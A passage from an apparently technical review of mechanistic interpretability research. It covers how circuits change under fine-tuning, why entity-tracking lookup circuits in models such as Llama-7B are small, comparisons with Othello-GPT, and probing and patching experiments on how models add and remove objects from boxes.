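where $c_t$ counts the nodes (or the edges) that enter or leave the circuit on the way to checkpoint $t$, $n$ is the number of checkpoints after the start, and $S$ is how many nodes (or edges) the circuit had to begin with. For example, if a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 100 of them change per checkpoint on average, the rate is 10%.

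Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes in the three tasks that Wang, Hu and colleagues examined most closely. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the changes became smaller as training went on. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reorganizing edges, and they contrast this with the finding by Prakash and colleagues that circuits only gain components.

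Both studies found that most of the nodes stay the same, so they disagree less than they seem to. Prakash and colleagues kept all the connections among their chosen heads, so they could hardly have noticed if fine-tuning had rearranged those connections. Wang, Hu and colleagues fixed the size of the circuit at 5% of connections, so their method can't show a circuit gaining connections without losing others. These choices partly determined the results on which the studies differ.

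The higher rate for edges is also partly due to how changes are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does, so if fine-tuning replaces four of a head's ten connections in the circuit, the node still counts as unchanged. Small shifts in estimated importance can also move connections near the 5% cutoff into or out of the circuit.

Some independent evidence suggests that the changes in connections matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues used these changes to choose five layers for a larger LoRA correction. For addition and subtraction up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. On the other tasks and number ranges, the advantage was between 0.5 and 6.9 points. This consistent advantage would be hard to explain if the measured changes were only noise.

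The choice of task may matter more than the choice of method. Goat and FLoat got better at box lookups as a by-product of training on something else. That training didn't reward a new way of finding objects in boxes, so it isn't surprising that the old way remained. Training directly on a task is more likely to change the mechanism a model uses for it. Starting accuracy distinguishes the two studies less clearly, since Llama's 66% on boxes isn't very far above Pythia's 46.9% on small additions.

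When a model is fine-tuned on a task it can barely do, the new skill may reuse parts of existing ones, though the evidence is modest. On two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, fine-tuning raised the base model's accuracy from 0.9% to about 60% or more. Of the 100 most important connections for this task, 69 were also among the top 100 in the combined circuits for its two component operations. The circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 connections with the circuit for multiplication and division.

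In their ethics statement, Prakash and colleagues suggest that if developers build safe base models, there is much less risk that fine-tuning will introduce dangerous behaviours. That would follow if fine-tuning could only strengthen what a model already does. But their experiments cover one harmless skill that the base model already had and that the fine-tuning wasn't meant to change. Someone who fine-tunes a model to misbehave would be training directly for the change, which is closer to what Wang, Hu and colleagues studied.

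## Why a lookup of this kind can be localized

The box circuit in Llama-7B is small, and most of it still works after fine-tuning. Whether other kinds of entity tracking should have small circuits too depends on why this one does. Four features of the task and two features of the method could each have contributed:

- The list fills each box once, so one earlier position settles the answer.
- The answer is a word in the prompt, so the model can copy it and doesn't have to compute it.
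- The question comes last and names one box, so the model never needs the contents of all seven at once.
- Every prompt follows one template, so each step happens at a predictable token.
- Every answer is a single token, and the score is accuracy.
- The search covers only attention heads.

Nobody seems to have varied all six, so any ranking of them is partly conjecture.

### Two other small circuits

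The task about John and Mary has nearly all of these features. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for it in GPT-2 small that uses 26 of the model's 144 heads and 1.1% of the head-position pairs. The heads fall into seven classes. Heads at the second "John" detect that the name has already occurred. Other heads carry this information to the last token, where "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

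The name movers copy the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two signals steer the name movers away from "John". One carries the word and the other carries its position, which has the larger effect. Similarly, in Llama-7B, positional information directs the heads that copy the object.

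The other comparison is with Chinchilla, a much larger DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They ranked every head and MLP layer by its direct contribution to the correct letter at the last token. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

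The 32 heads are only 0.6% of Chinchilla's 5,120, compared with 6.5% for the box circuit and 18% for the John and Mary circuit. But the 45 components are only the last stage of the computation, and the evidence about earlier stages is preliminary. Lieberum and colleagues also studied only the part of the task that most resembles a lookup, which is how the model finds the letter for an answer it has already identified. They set aside how it identifies the right answer.

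These successes are less independent than they look, because researchers choose tasks they expect to be able to analyze. Wang and colleagues picked theirs partly because a simple algorithm solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reuses the same task and gives similar reasons, including single-token answers that are easy to score and templates that vary in controlled ways.

Together, the three studies make it likely that lookups of this general form have small circuits in many models. They can't show which feature of the tasks is responsible, because the tasks share most of their features and differ only in minor ways. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and scored the model's preference between two names, so a small circuit doesn't require a single template or an accuracy score.

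### Features of the task

When the list fills each box once, the model has to find only one clause, so a single route from the question back to that clause is enough. If a later sentence adds an object, the model has to find two clauses and might need a second set of heads. This explanation would be doubtful if the original heads still handled every sentence when several contributed to the answer. Tang and colleagues tested one added object and found the same four groups of heads, but the heads in groups C and D were largely different.

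Copying should also keep a circuit small, because a head that can copy one word can copy many others, whereas computing an answer may take a different rule for each case. But one comparison points the other way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for a lookup task and for additions such as 10 + 50. When each circuit could keep 5% of the model's connections, faithfulness was 0.92 for addition and only 0.60 for lookup.

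This evidence against the copying explanation is weak because the addition prompts were much shorter and each MLP layer counted as a single component. Earlier work cited in the paper found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules. Many such rules could fit inside a few MLP layers, which would make the addition circuit look more compact than it is.

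Removing an object from a box is a more direct test, because the model then has to avoid outputting a word that is in the prompt. Tang and colleagues looked for a specific circuit for removals and did not find one.

Because the question comes at the end, the model can leave most of its computation until the relevant box has been specified. In Llama-7B, only group D operates on the list itself, and the full model performs nearly as well without that group.

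A model couldn't use this shortcut to answer a question about every box, such as which boxes contain fruit. If a small circuit were still enough to answer that question, the shortcut wouldn't be what keeps the lookup circuit small. No circuit study of the box task seems to have tested this. Tang and colleagues found that the queried box's contents were readable at the last token but the state of all the boxes mostly wasn't, so their models apparently take the shortcut even when objects move. They suspect that prompts encourage this by naming each object that an operation affects.

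Researchers have varied the template more than any of the other five features. The template could make a circuit look small in two ways, the first of which involves the search. The search averages over many prompts and counts a head separately at each token position, so a single head would turn into many nodes if the label in the question came at a different position in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues addressed this by marking the role of each part of a prompt and comparing prompts role by role. They got better trade-offs between size and faithfulness than earlier methods, even with prompts of different lengths. So a search may not need a rigid template if someone labels the parts of each prompt.

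The other possibility is that the model uses different heads for different wordings, in which case one template reveals only one of several circuits. The evidence on this conflicts:

- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Different templates produced different circuits, with little overlap.
- *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also studied agreement, but found a circuit that works in many templates. Under most changes to the original wording, it was sufficient in 81–88% of cases, compared with 83% for the original. Adding an adverb before the verb was the exception.
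- *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the John and Mary circuit on prompts where the algorithm attributed to it should fail. The circuit kept working and even outperformed the full model.
- In Chinchilla, different separators between the options or a missing introductory sentence made little difference to the heads that copy the letter. With random letters in place of A to D, Lieberum and colleagues' simplified description of those heads worked much less well. With numbers, Chinchilla did the task badly, and the heads didn't seem to help.

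The results closest to the box task come from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, which varied the syntax, complexity and subject matter of lookup prompts in two models. For 101 pairs of variants, it tested whether the circuit found with each variant also worked on the other. Both circuits worked in 28 pairs, only one worked in 70, and neither worked in 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first entity had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for the first and eighth entities shared 41% of the connections that either one contained, while circuits for neighbouring entities shared 60–76%.

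That is a large change for prompts that differ only in the entity asked about. In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues pooled questions about all seven places in the list, so their 72 nodes could combine several overlapping circuits. The same paper shows that this can happen unnoticed. When it pooled two unrelated tasks, the search returned one circuit that worked on both, and between 88% and 99% of its connections came from the separate circuits for the two tasks. A combination of 72 nodes would still be compact, but "the circuit" would be a less accurate name for it.

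### Features of the method

Accuracy depends only on which next token the circuit ranks as most likely. A circuit that gives "cup" a probability of 0.2 does as well as one that gives it 0.6, as long as no other token is more likely. The answers are also single tokens, so the test ends after one. Components that set the model's confidence or finish a longer answer can therefore be left out of the circuit without lowering its score.

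One model's results on a single task can vary considerably with the choice of score. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of prompts, but the correct name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, perhaps because words other than the two names can also rank first. It is easier for a circuit to reproduce the preference between two names than the probability of every word.

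Lieberum and colleagues deliberately made a similar choice. They wanted to know how the model picks an answer, so they measured each component's contribution to the correct letter relative to the average of the four letters. This excludes components whose role is to make the model answer with a letter at all. The researchers acknowledge that a full investigation would need both kinds of measurement.

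For the box task, one could repeat the search with objects that take several tokens, or require the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. If either search still produced about 72 nodes, the scoring probably wouldn't explain the circuit's size. Neither experiment seems to have been done.

A lookup consists largely of moving information between tokens, which is what attention heads do, so a search confined to heads covers much of the computation. On a task that mainly transforms information, the same kind of search could return an equally small circuit, containing a few heads that deliver the inputs but missing the components that transform them.

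Lieberum and colleagues included MLP layers in their study of Chinchilla, which gives some idea of what a wider search might find. Thirteen of the 45 components were MLP layers, and most of those contributed strongly to one or two letters but did little for the others or even worked against them. The heads that copy the correct letter also depend on information that many early and middle MLP layers write at the letters' positions. Even matching an answer with its letter therefore involves a lot of processing outside the heads.

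The number of MLP layers is still a crude measure, since it doesn't show how many neurons in a layer are active or what each does. Lieberum and colleagues recommend that future work use neurons, or groups of neurons, as the unit. For Llama-7B, a search at that level would show whether the processing between the 72 nodes is compact as well. If it were, the restriction to heads would matter much less.

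### Othello, where the model has to compute the state

The usual examples of diffuse state tracking are board games such as Othello. Each move in Othello flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, so a square can change colour many times. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, now called Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves such as "D3, E3" without giving it the rules or the board. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the model has 8 layers and was trained on 20 million games. It predicts legal next moves more than 99% of the time.

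This task lacks most of the features that make the box lookup convenient. A square's colour can depend on many earlier moves, and no token records which discs a move flips. The model can't copy its answer from an earlier move, because players may only use empty squares. It also has to consider the whole board at every move, since a legal move could be anywhere.

Researchers can nevertheless read the board from the model's activations. Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to do this well, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might itself be computing the board. Nanda and colleagues largely removed this worry by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. With those labels, a linear probe was more than 99% accurate from the end of layer four onwards. When researchers edit the board in the activations, the model predicts moves that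 are legal on the edited board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models that they trained on Othello, so the finding isn't specific to one network. But the computation that produces these features could be compact or diffuse, as with any readable state.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, makes the main case for diffuseness. It traces one rule in detail. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule produces errors when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct them. The report also found 610 neurons that detect patterns making a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each favour a single move cover 75.2% of them.

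Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well, and the rest probably take part in more distributed computations. They then ablated the neurons for one pattern on positions where that pattern made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% for a control pattern. The neurons matter, but Singh and colleagues take the incomplete effect as a sign that other mechanisms also contribute.

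Most of these numbers, however, concern how the model works out legal moves from the board. There is less evidence about how it keeps the board up to date, which is the part that resembles entity tracking. That evidence is mainly the A4 rule and the observation that the model's estimate of a square often rises and falls from layer to layer, as would happen if many imperfect rules were adding up.

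There is also evidence for a more organized mechanism. Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) examines how the model computes which discs a move flips. Singh and colleagues describe Maar's result as global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership forward through the game, and they distinguish these circuits from the local rules in their own work.

The interim report doesn't rule out a single succinct algorithm. One reader commented that a transformer running a short program in parallel would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks. That is a good objection to calling the rules heuristics, but it doesn't make the computation compact. If every part of the board needs its own neurons, the computation needs more than a few components, even if the whole system has a short description.

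The number of neurons is also hard to compare with 72 nodes. If every layer is as wide as layer 5, the 610 neurons are about 4% of the total, a smaller share than the box circuit's 6.5% of distinct heads. But the model could need a much larger share for the whole task, because these neurons cover only one part of it.

Perhaps the most useful evidence comes from comparing two tasks within Othello-GPT. The interim report describes a circuit that determines whether a square is blank, which the model used throughout a test set of 50 games. For whether an occupied square is "mine" or "yours", the report found only signs of many separate rules. A square stays occupied once it has been played, so one earlier move settles whether it is blank, but its colour can keep changing. This comparison is better than one between Othello and boxes because the model and its training are the same for both tasks.

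The idea that repeated changes make a computation diffuse is a conjecture. The researchers didn't check whether the model relies only on the circuit for blank squares, and their failure to find a similar one for colour doesn't show that none exists. The two also differ in more than the number of changes, because a square's colour depends on neighbouring squares.

Comparisons between Othello-GPT and Llama-7B are weaker still, because both the tasks and the models differ in many ways. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and trained only on random legal moves, so it could devote all of its capacity to one game, while Llama-7B learned lookups as a small part of predicting ordinary text. The interim report suggests that Othello-GPT may be much too large for its task and therefore able to memorize many rules. A smaller Othello model might have found a more compact way to track the board, and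 researchers could test this by training models of different sizes.

### What each reason predicts when contents change

The predictions below are conjectures. Each describes what one would expect if that feature were an important reason for the small circuit.

| Feature of the original study | Prediction once contents change |
|---|---|
| The list fills each box once | Boxes that nothing affects still need only the original heads, and each further relevant operation tends to add heads |
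| The model can copy the answer | Added objects are easy to localize, while removed objects need a different mechanism that is harder to find |
| The question comes last and names one box | The circuit stays small if the model can work back from the question, and grows if it first has to work out the contents of other boxes |
| Every prompt follows one template | Heads found with one order or wording of operations work less well with another |
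| Answers are single tokens, scored for accuracy | Boxes with several objects need more heads once the score covers the complete contents |
| The search covers only heads | The number of heads stays modest, but more of the work happens in MLP layers that the search doesn't count |

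## Testing the circuit when box contents change

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether the Llama-7B findings extend to changing contents. They put the operations back into the box task, looked for the state of the boxes in the models' activations, and searched for the heads that handle each kind of operation. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes an object out of a box, and MOVE takes an object from one box to another. Here is an invented prompt in their format:

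> The lamp is in Box 0, the watch is in Box 1, the book and the cup are in Box 2, the hat is in Box 3, the map is in Box 4, the bell is in Box 5, the coin is in Box 6. Put the key into Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 2. Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

| After this sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening list | lamp | watch | book, cup |
| Put the key into Box 1 | lamp | watch, key | book, cup |
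| Remove the cup from Box 2 | lamp | watch, key | book |
| Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | watch, key, lamp | book |

A correct answer names the watch, the key and the lamp, in any order. Prompts can have up to twelve operations. Tang and colleagues use Kim and Schuster's dataset but put objects before box labels, as Prakash and colleagues did. Unlike Prakash and colleagues, they normally number the boxes in order, so a label indicates the box's place in the list.

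Every operation names the objects it affects, and no two objects in the standard prompts have the same name, so the last sentence that mentions an object is enough to determine where it is. In the example, the final operation alone shows that the lamp is in Box 1. Adding operations makes the prompt longer and the relevant sentences harder to find, but a model never has to work out the result of one operation before applying the next.

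### How accurately the models answer

Tang and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B (a Llama 2 model trained further on code) and Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows the rounded percentage of answers from the two larger models that name exactly the right objects, grouped by the number of operations that affect the queried box.

| Model and prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
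| CodeLlama-13B, bare text | 5 | 23 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| The same, without empty boxes | 13 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-13B, two worked examples | 16 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, bare text | 29 | 56 | 27 | 43 | 30 | 50 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction | 75 | 42 | 60 | 39 | 43 | 38 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples | 91 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 69 | 67 | 57 |

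With worked examples, the 70B model's accuracy falls from 91% to 57% as the number of operations increases. With bare text, accuracy alternately rises and falls, probably more because of the number of objects in the box than because of tracking. Most boxes start with one object. If most operations add or remove one object, a box holds none or two after an odd number of operations, and one or three after an even number. A single object is the easiest answer to give, and an empty box is the hardest because the bare text doesn't include the instruction to write "nothing". With that instruction, the 70B model does better after one operation than after two.

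These models are no longer near the frontier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found that recent Gemini, Claude and GPT models handle overwritten values well and fail mainly on harder kinds of update.

The box task may also make small models look worse than they are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* tested models on short stories in which somebody tidies a room, and asked where an object ended up. Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, matched human accuracy at telling a correct continuation from an incorrect one. This task is easier than listing a box's contents, though, because in the published examples the answer is always the last place mentioned with the object. The paper leaves open whether the mechanisms researchers find in box prompts also operate in stories.

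Most of the experiments on mechanisms used the bare text, which needs the least computing, and kept only prompts where the model's first word was right. With one PUT, CodeLlama's first word is right 91% of the time but its whole answer only 19% of the time. Gemma's first word is right 62% or 71% of the time (the paper gives both figures) and its whole answer 1% of the time. With one REMOVE, CodeLlama's figures are 84% and 32%. The experiments therefore explain much better how a model finds one correct object than how it puts together a full list.

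### Is the state there before the question?

Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the final "the" to find out how the model tracks the boxes. It could update a record of all seven boxes after each sentence, or it could wait until the question names a box and only then collect the relevant information.

One set of probes was meant to decode the full state. For each of the 100 possible objects, a probe predicted which of the seven boxes held it, or "not present". A second set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, and a third whether the prompt mentioned the object. The scores include only mentioned objects, because the rest are trivially absent.

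In CodeLlama-13B, the full-state probes always scored below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The mention probes also did well, so the vector contains information about objects in other boxes, but apparently not about which box each object is in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The score of 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because a probe can score highly by always answering "absent". If a prompt mentions ten objects and two are in the queried box, such a probe scores 0.8. Tang and colleagues therefore also report that their probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and that 57% of the objects the probes identified as being in the box were actually there. These results are still much better than those for the same kind of probe at the box label in the question, where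 the figures were 36% and 9%.

The full state could have been present earlier and faded by the last token, "the". Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop after the last operation and the other tokens of the question, but "the" gave the best results. They then looked for a running record at the box labels inside the operations. After "Put the key into Box 1", for example, the vector at "1" might encode that Box 1 now holds the watch and the key. Probes at these labels found only 29% of the right objects in CodeLlama and 51% in the 70B model, and at most 15% of the objects the probes assigned to a box belonged there.

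This last test is weaker than the others because it used only the final layer. Tang and colleagues chose that layer because the queried box's contents were most readable there at the final "the", where the model is about to name an item in the box. After "Box 1" in an operation, the next token is usually a full stop, so a record of the contents could easily sit in the middle layers and be gone by the final one.

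The remaining possibility is that the model works through the operations in order, in successive layers, after it has read the question. In the example, Box 1 holds the watch, then the watch and the key, then all three objects. If so, probes for the earlier contents should be most accurate in earlier layers. Instead, the earlier contents were somewhat readable in about the same layers as the final contents, but with lower accuracy, as one would expect simply because the lists overlap. For this test, Tang and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the missing stages are not just a result of wrong answers.

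Together, the probes suggest that the models gather the relevant sentences in parallel when they reach the question. This strategy suits these prompts because no operation depends on the result of another. Tang and colleagues likewise suspect that naming the objects in every operation makes models less likely to keep an inventory.

The linear probes make it unlikely that the model keeps a complete, simply encoded list of box contents in any of the places where Tang and colleagues looked, but they can't rule out an inventory altogether. Box contents could be readable only in terms that nobody has tried, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. A model could also spread its inventory over many tokens, with a little at each object, and use attention heads to assemble it when needed, which no probe that reads one vector at a time would find.

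### Adding an object

For PUT, Tang and colleagues repeated the path patching search for four groups of heads. In the prompts they used, the queried box has one object from the opening list and one added by a PUT sentence. They ran the search once for heads that raise the listed object's score and once for heads that raise the added object's score.

| Group | CodeLlama-13B, listed object | CodeLlama-13B, added object | Gemma-2-2B, listed object | Gemma-2-2B, added object |
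|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 37 | 13 | 16 |
| B | 26 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| C | 25 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 106 | 118 | 50 | 41 |

They ranked the heads and cut each list at its elbow, where the scores flatten out, instead of fixing the group sizes in advance. For added objects in Gemma, this gave only 33 heads (14, 2, 10 and 7). These were not enough, so they included more until the circuit reached 90% of the full model's score.

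CodeLlama-13B has 1,600 heads, and each of its circuits involves at most about 7% of them, much like the box circuit in Llama-7B. Gemma-2-2B has only 208 heads, and its circuits may use a fifth to a quarter of them. The Llama-7B circuit was pruned to 72 nodes. Tang and colleagues don't describe pruning theirs, so their circuits could probably be smaller.

In CodeLlama, the circuits for listed and added objects share a fair number of heads in groups A and B, which work at the last token, but very few in groups C and D. Gemma shows a similar pattern, with high overlap in A and B. The difference in group D is expected, because its heads are active at the label in the opening list for listed objects and at the label in the PUT sentence for added ones. The difference in group C is more surprising, because its heads are active at the label in the question in both cases. If the two circuits share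 almost no heads in C and D, one PUT sentence increases the number of heads CodeLlama needs for the lookup by as many as about 60.

The PUT circuit may use different heads because of where the added object appears in the prompt, rather than because of the operation. The PUT sentence always comes after the list, so the added object always appears later than the listed ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* found that even in a plain lookup, the circuit changes with the queried item's position. Comparing the PUT circuit with a circuit for the last object in the list would show how much of the difference is due to position alone.

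In Tang and colleagues' published example of their search, the replacement prompt has different objects but the same boxes in the same order, with the same question. A head that passes on only an object's position would then have nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it would change almost nothing. Prakash and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the labels and the question too. Either the groups that Tang and colleagues found pass on more than position, or the search could have missed some heads that pass on only position.

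To test whether heads with the same role are interchangeable, Tang and colleagues replaced one group in the circuit for listed objects with its counterpart from the circuit for added objects, and vice versa, then measured how well the resulting circuit worked. In CodeLlama, group D was the most interchangeable, although its two versions share few heads. In Gemma, every group except C could largely replace its counterpart. Different heads can evidently perform the same function, attaching an object to a box.

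The better evidence that PUT reuses the lookup's design comes from copying the last token's vector between prompts. The original prompt starts with the apple in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2, then puts the map in Box 3 and the photo in Box 1. The question is about Box 1, so the correct answer is the apple and the photo. The alternate prompt has the same question but different objects, and Box 1 comes second in the list and first among the PUT sentences. When Tang and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the alternate run into the original run at the middle layers, the model tended towards "jade" and "map", the second object in the original list and the first object in its PUT sentences. Since the alternate prompt contains neither object, the vector must carry something like their positions.

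They then looked for the part of the vector responsible, by learning which directions they could discard without losing the effect. The directions they selected using only listed objects worked just as well for added ones, and the other way round. In both CodeLlama and Gemma, the model therefore seems to use one format for positions, regardless of whether an object was there from the start. (They copied the whole vector at the last token, so this result doesn't depend on having found the right heads.)

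CodeLlama still gives both objects in only about a fifth of its answers. It usually names either the listed object or the added one and stops. The circuits explain how it can find either object, but the update requires combining them, which the model mostly fails to do. Finding a circuit for the combination would require a model that combines them reliably, such as Llama-3.1-70B with worked examples. Tang and colleagues didn't run path patching on that model because of the cost.

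### Removing an object

REMOVE is harder to study because a correct output leaves out the removed object. Patching copies a signal from one prompt to another, and there may be no signal for an absent object. A suitable second prompt is also hard to construct, because it makes no sense to remove an object that was never in the box.

Tang and colleagues therefore began with a prompt that put an apple and a cake in Box 0, and compared the model's score for "apple" with and without the sentence "Remove the apple from Box 0". In CodeLlama, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the prompt, perhaps because it made clearer that the model should name one of them. The removed object's score stayed about the same on average, so it dropped relative to the others.

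The model also favored "apple" less when asked about Box 0 if the apple had been removed from Box 1. The effect was smaller but significant. This does no harm in the standard prompts, where an object removed from one box isn't in any other. But it suggests that the model marks the apple as gone from every box, not just the one it was removed from. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that Tang and colleagues checked behaved similarly, including Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which had no extra training on code.

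They looked for this mark with another set of probes, one for each of the 700 combinations of box and object. Each probe classified its combination as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". The information could be read from both the object and the box label in a REMOVE sentence, most clearly in layers 5 to 10.

To find out which of the two the model uses, they erased the information at one token and let the model continue. If the rows of $W$ are the probe's weight vectors and $h$ is the model's vector at that token, projecting $h$ into the null space of $W$ gives

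$$h' = h - W^{+}W\,h,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. Since $Wh' = 0$, the probe can no longer tell the three options apart, while everything in $h$ that the probe ignores stays the same.

In one example, CodeLlama reads "Remove the cup from Box 2" and correctly answers "book" when asked about Box 2. When Tang and colleagues erased the information at the object ("cup") at a single early layer, the model tended to include the removed object in its answer again and to keep the others. Erasing it at the box label had no such effect. They also tried stronger interventions at the label, erasing the information over many layers at once, reversing the "removed" signal and strengthening the "exists" signal, but none brought the object back. Experiments on Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

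The model thus seems to use a removal tag attached to the object's name rather than the more specific information at the box label. For PUT, it relies on the box label instead, since erasing the "exists" signal there most cleanly makes the model omit the added object.

MOVE seems to combine the two, with a removal tag on the object and an "exists" tag at the destination's label. But if "Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1" marks the lamp as gone everywhere, the model should leave it out of Box 1 as well. In the cases Tang and colleagues analyzed, the model still placed the moved object in its new box, so the "exists" tag must sometimes outweigh the removal tag, or a moved object must get a somewhat different tag from a removed one. They don't resolve which explanation is right.

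The tag probably doesn't explain most errors on ordinary REMOVE prompts. In CodeLlama, the removed object's relative score fell about as much when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly.

How the tag affects the answer is unknown. Tang and colleagues tested whether the REMOVE sentence sends a position to the last token, as the opening list and PUT do. They patched the object, the box label, the full stop or the whole sentence from a prompt in which the removed object had a different position. If REMOVE sent a position, the model should then have dropped the object at that position in the original prompt. This happened at most about 15% of the time, when they patched the whole sentence. Some positional information may be involved, but it is unlikely to be the main signal.

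### Failures that the removal tag predicts

A tag that applies to every box works only if no two objects share a name and nobody puts a removed object back. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations in which the tag should fail.

| Situation | Example | Object wrongly left out: CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out: Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains" | 84% | 49% |
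| Two objects with the same name | One pill is in Box 0, and a jar and another pill are in Box 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains" | 56% | 27% |
| Removed object put back | The peach starts in Box 1. One sentence removes it, the next puts it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

In the hat example, Box 0 never contained a hat, so the instruction should change nothing and the hat should still be in Box 3. CodeLlama leaves out the object in 84% of such cases. This is the highest rate in the table, but it may not be the best evidence, because a person who read the instruction might assume the writer meant Box 3 and leave the hat out too.

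The pills are a cleaner test because the instruction isn't odd and the pill in Box 3 is plainly a different one. Both models leave that pill out less often here, but still in 56% and 27% of cases. Some of these omissions could come from the models' general tendency to list only some of a box's contents. Running the same prompts without the REMOVE sentence would show how many.

However, there is direct evidence that the tag contributes. Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the object in the REMOVE sentence in cases where a model had left the object out. CodeLlama then named the pill again in 73% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 74%. For the hat, the figures were 66% and 59%. These scores are for the best single layer, so they are somewhat optimistic, but erasing the tag wouldn't bring the object back if the models had left it out from a general habit of giving short answers.

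The peach shows that the account doesn't fit both models equally well. CodeLlama leaves the peach out of Box 0 in 62% of cases, and erasing the tag fixes only 24% of those. Tang and colleagues think that the model also has trouble with the order of the operations, which erasing a tag can't repair. Llama-3.1-70B almost never makes the mistake. (The reported repair rate of 50% means nothing for this model, because 1% of 300 prompts is about three.)

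If the tag in the 70B model suppressed the word "peach" for the rest of the prompt, putting the peach back shouldn't work. The simplest explanation is that the tag belongs to one mention of the peach, and the PUT sentence supplies a new, untagged mention that the model can copy from. The model may also detect which of the two sentences came later. Either way, the larger model can somehow let a later operation override an earlier one, which the smaller model mostly can't do.

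### What carries over from the lookup

The evidence that the finding extends to added objects is fairly convincing. The same kind of search finds the same four roles, heads from one circuit can often replace heads from the other, and the circuits share a format for positions. The circuits are also small in CodeLlama. But Tang and colleagues tested only half of compactness, by measuring how well the circuits work when the other heads contribute their average output. They don't report removing the circuit from the full model, so it is unknown whether other heads could take over.

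No one has found a compact circuit for removal, and Tang and colleagues say their own attempts failed. One may still exist, because a search for heads that raise the correct object's score will miss heads that lower a wrong object's score. Searching directly for such heads might do better, much as Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's score.

The erasure often brings back a removed object with a change at one token in one early layer, so the computation is localized at that point. This is a reason to expect that a search for the mechanism can succeed, although the later steps could still be spread across many components. Those steps may also involve more than suppression. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B handle "not" partly by suppressing the negated concept, but mainly by constructing a representation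 of what "not Y" means. A model could similarly represent what is left in the box, which a search for suppression would miss.

Another limitation is the use of prompts without worked examples. Llama-3.1-70B answers 91% of one-operation questions correctly with two worked examples, but only 29% without them. In CodeLlama, examples also changed how removal affected neighbouring objects, so a model that has seen examples may use different mechanisms. The circuits of a model that does the task well would matter most in practice.

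### One swap

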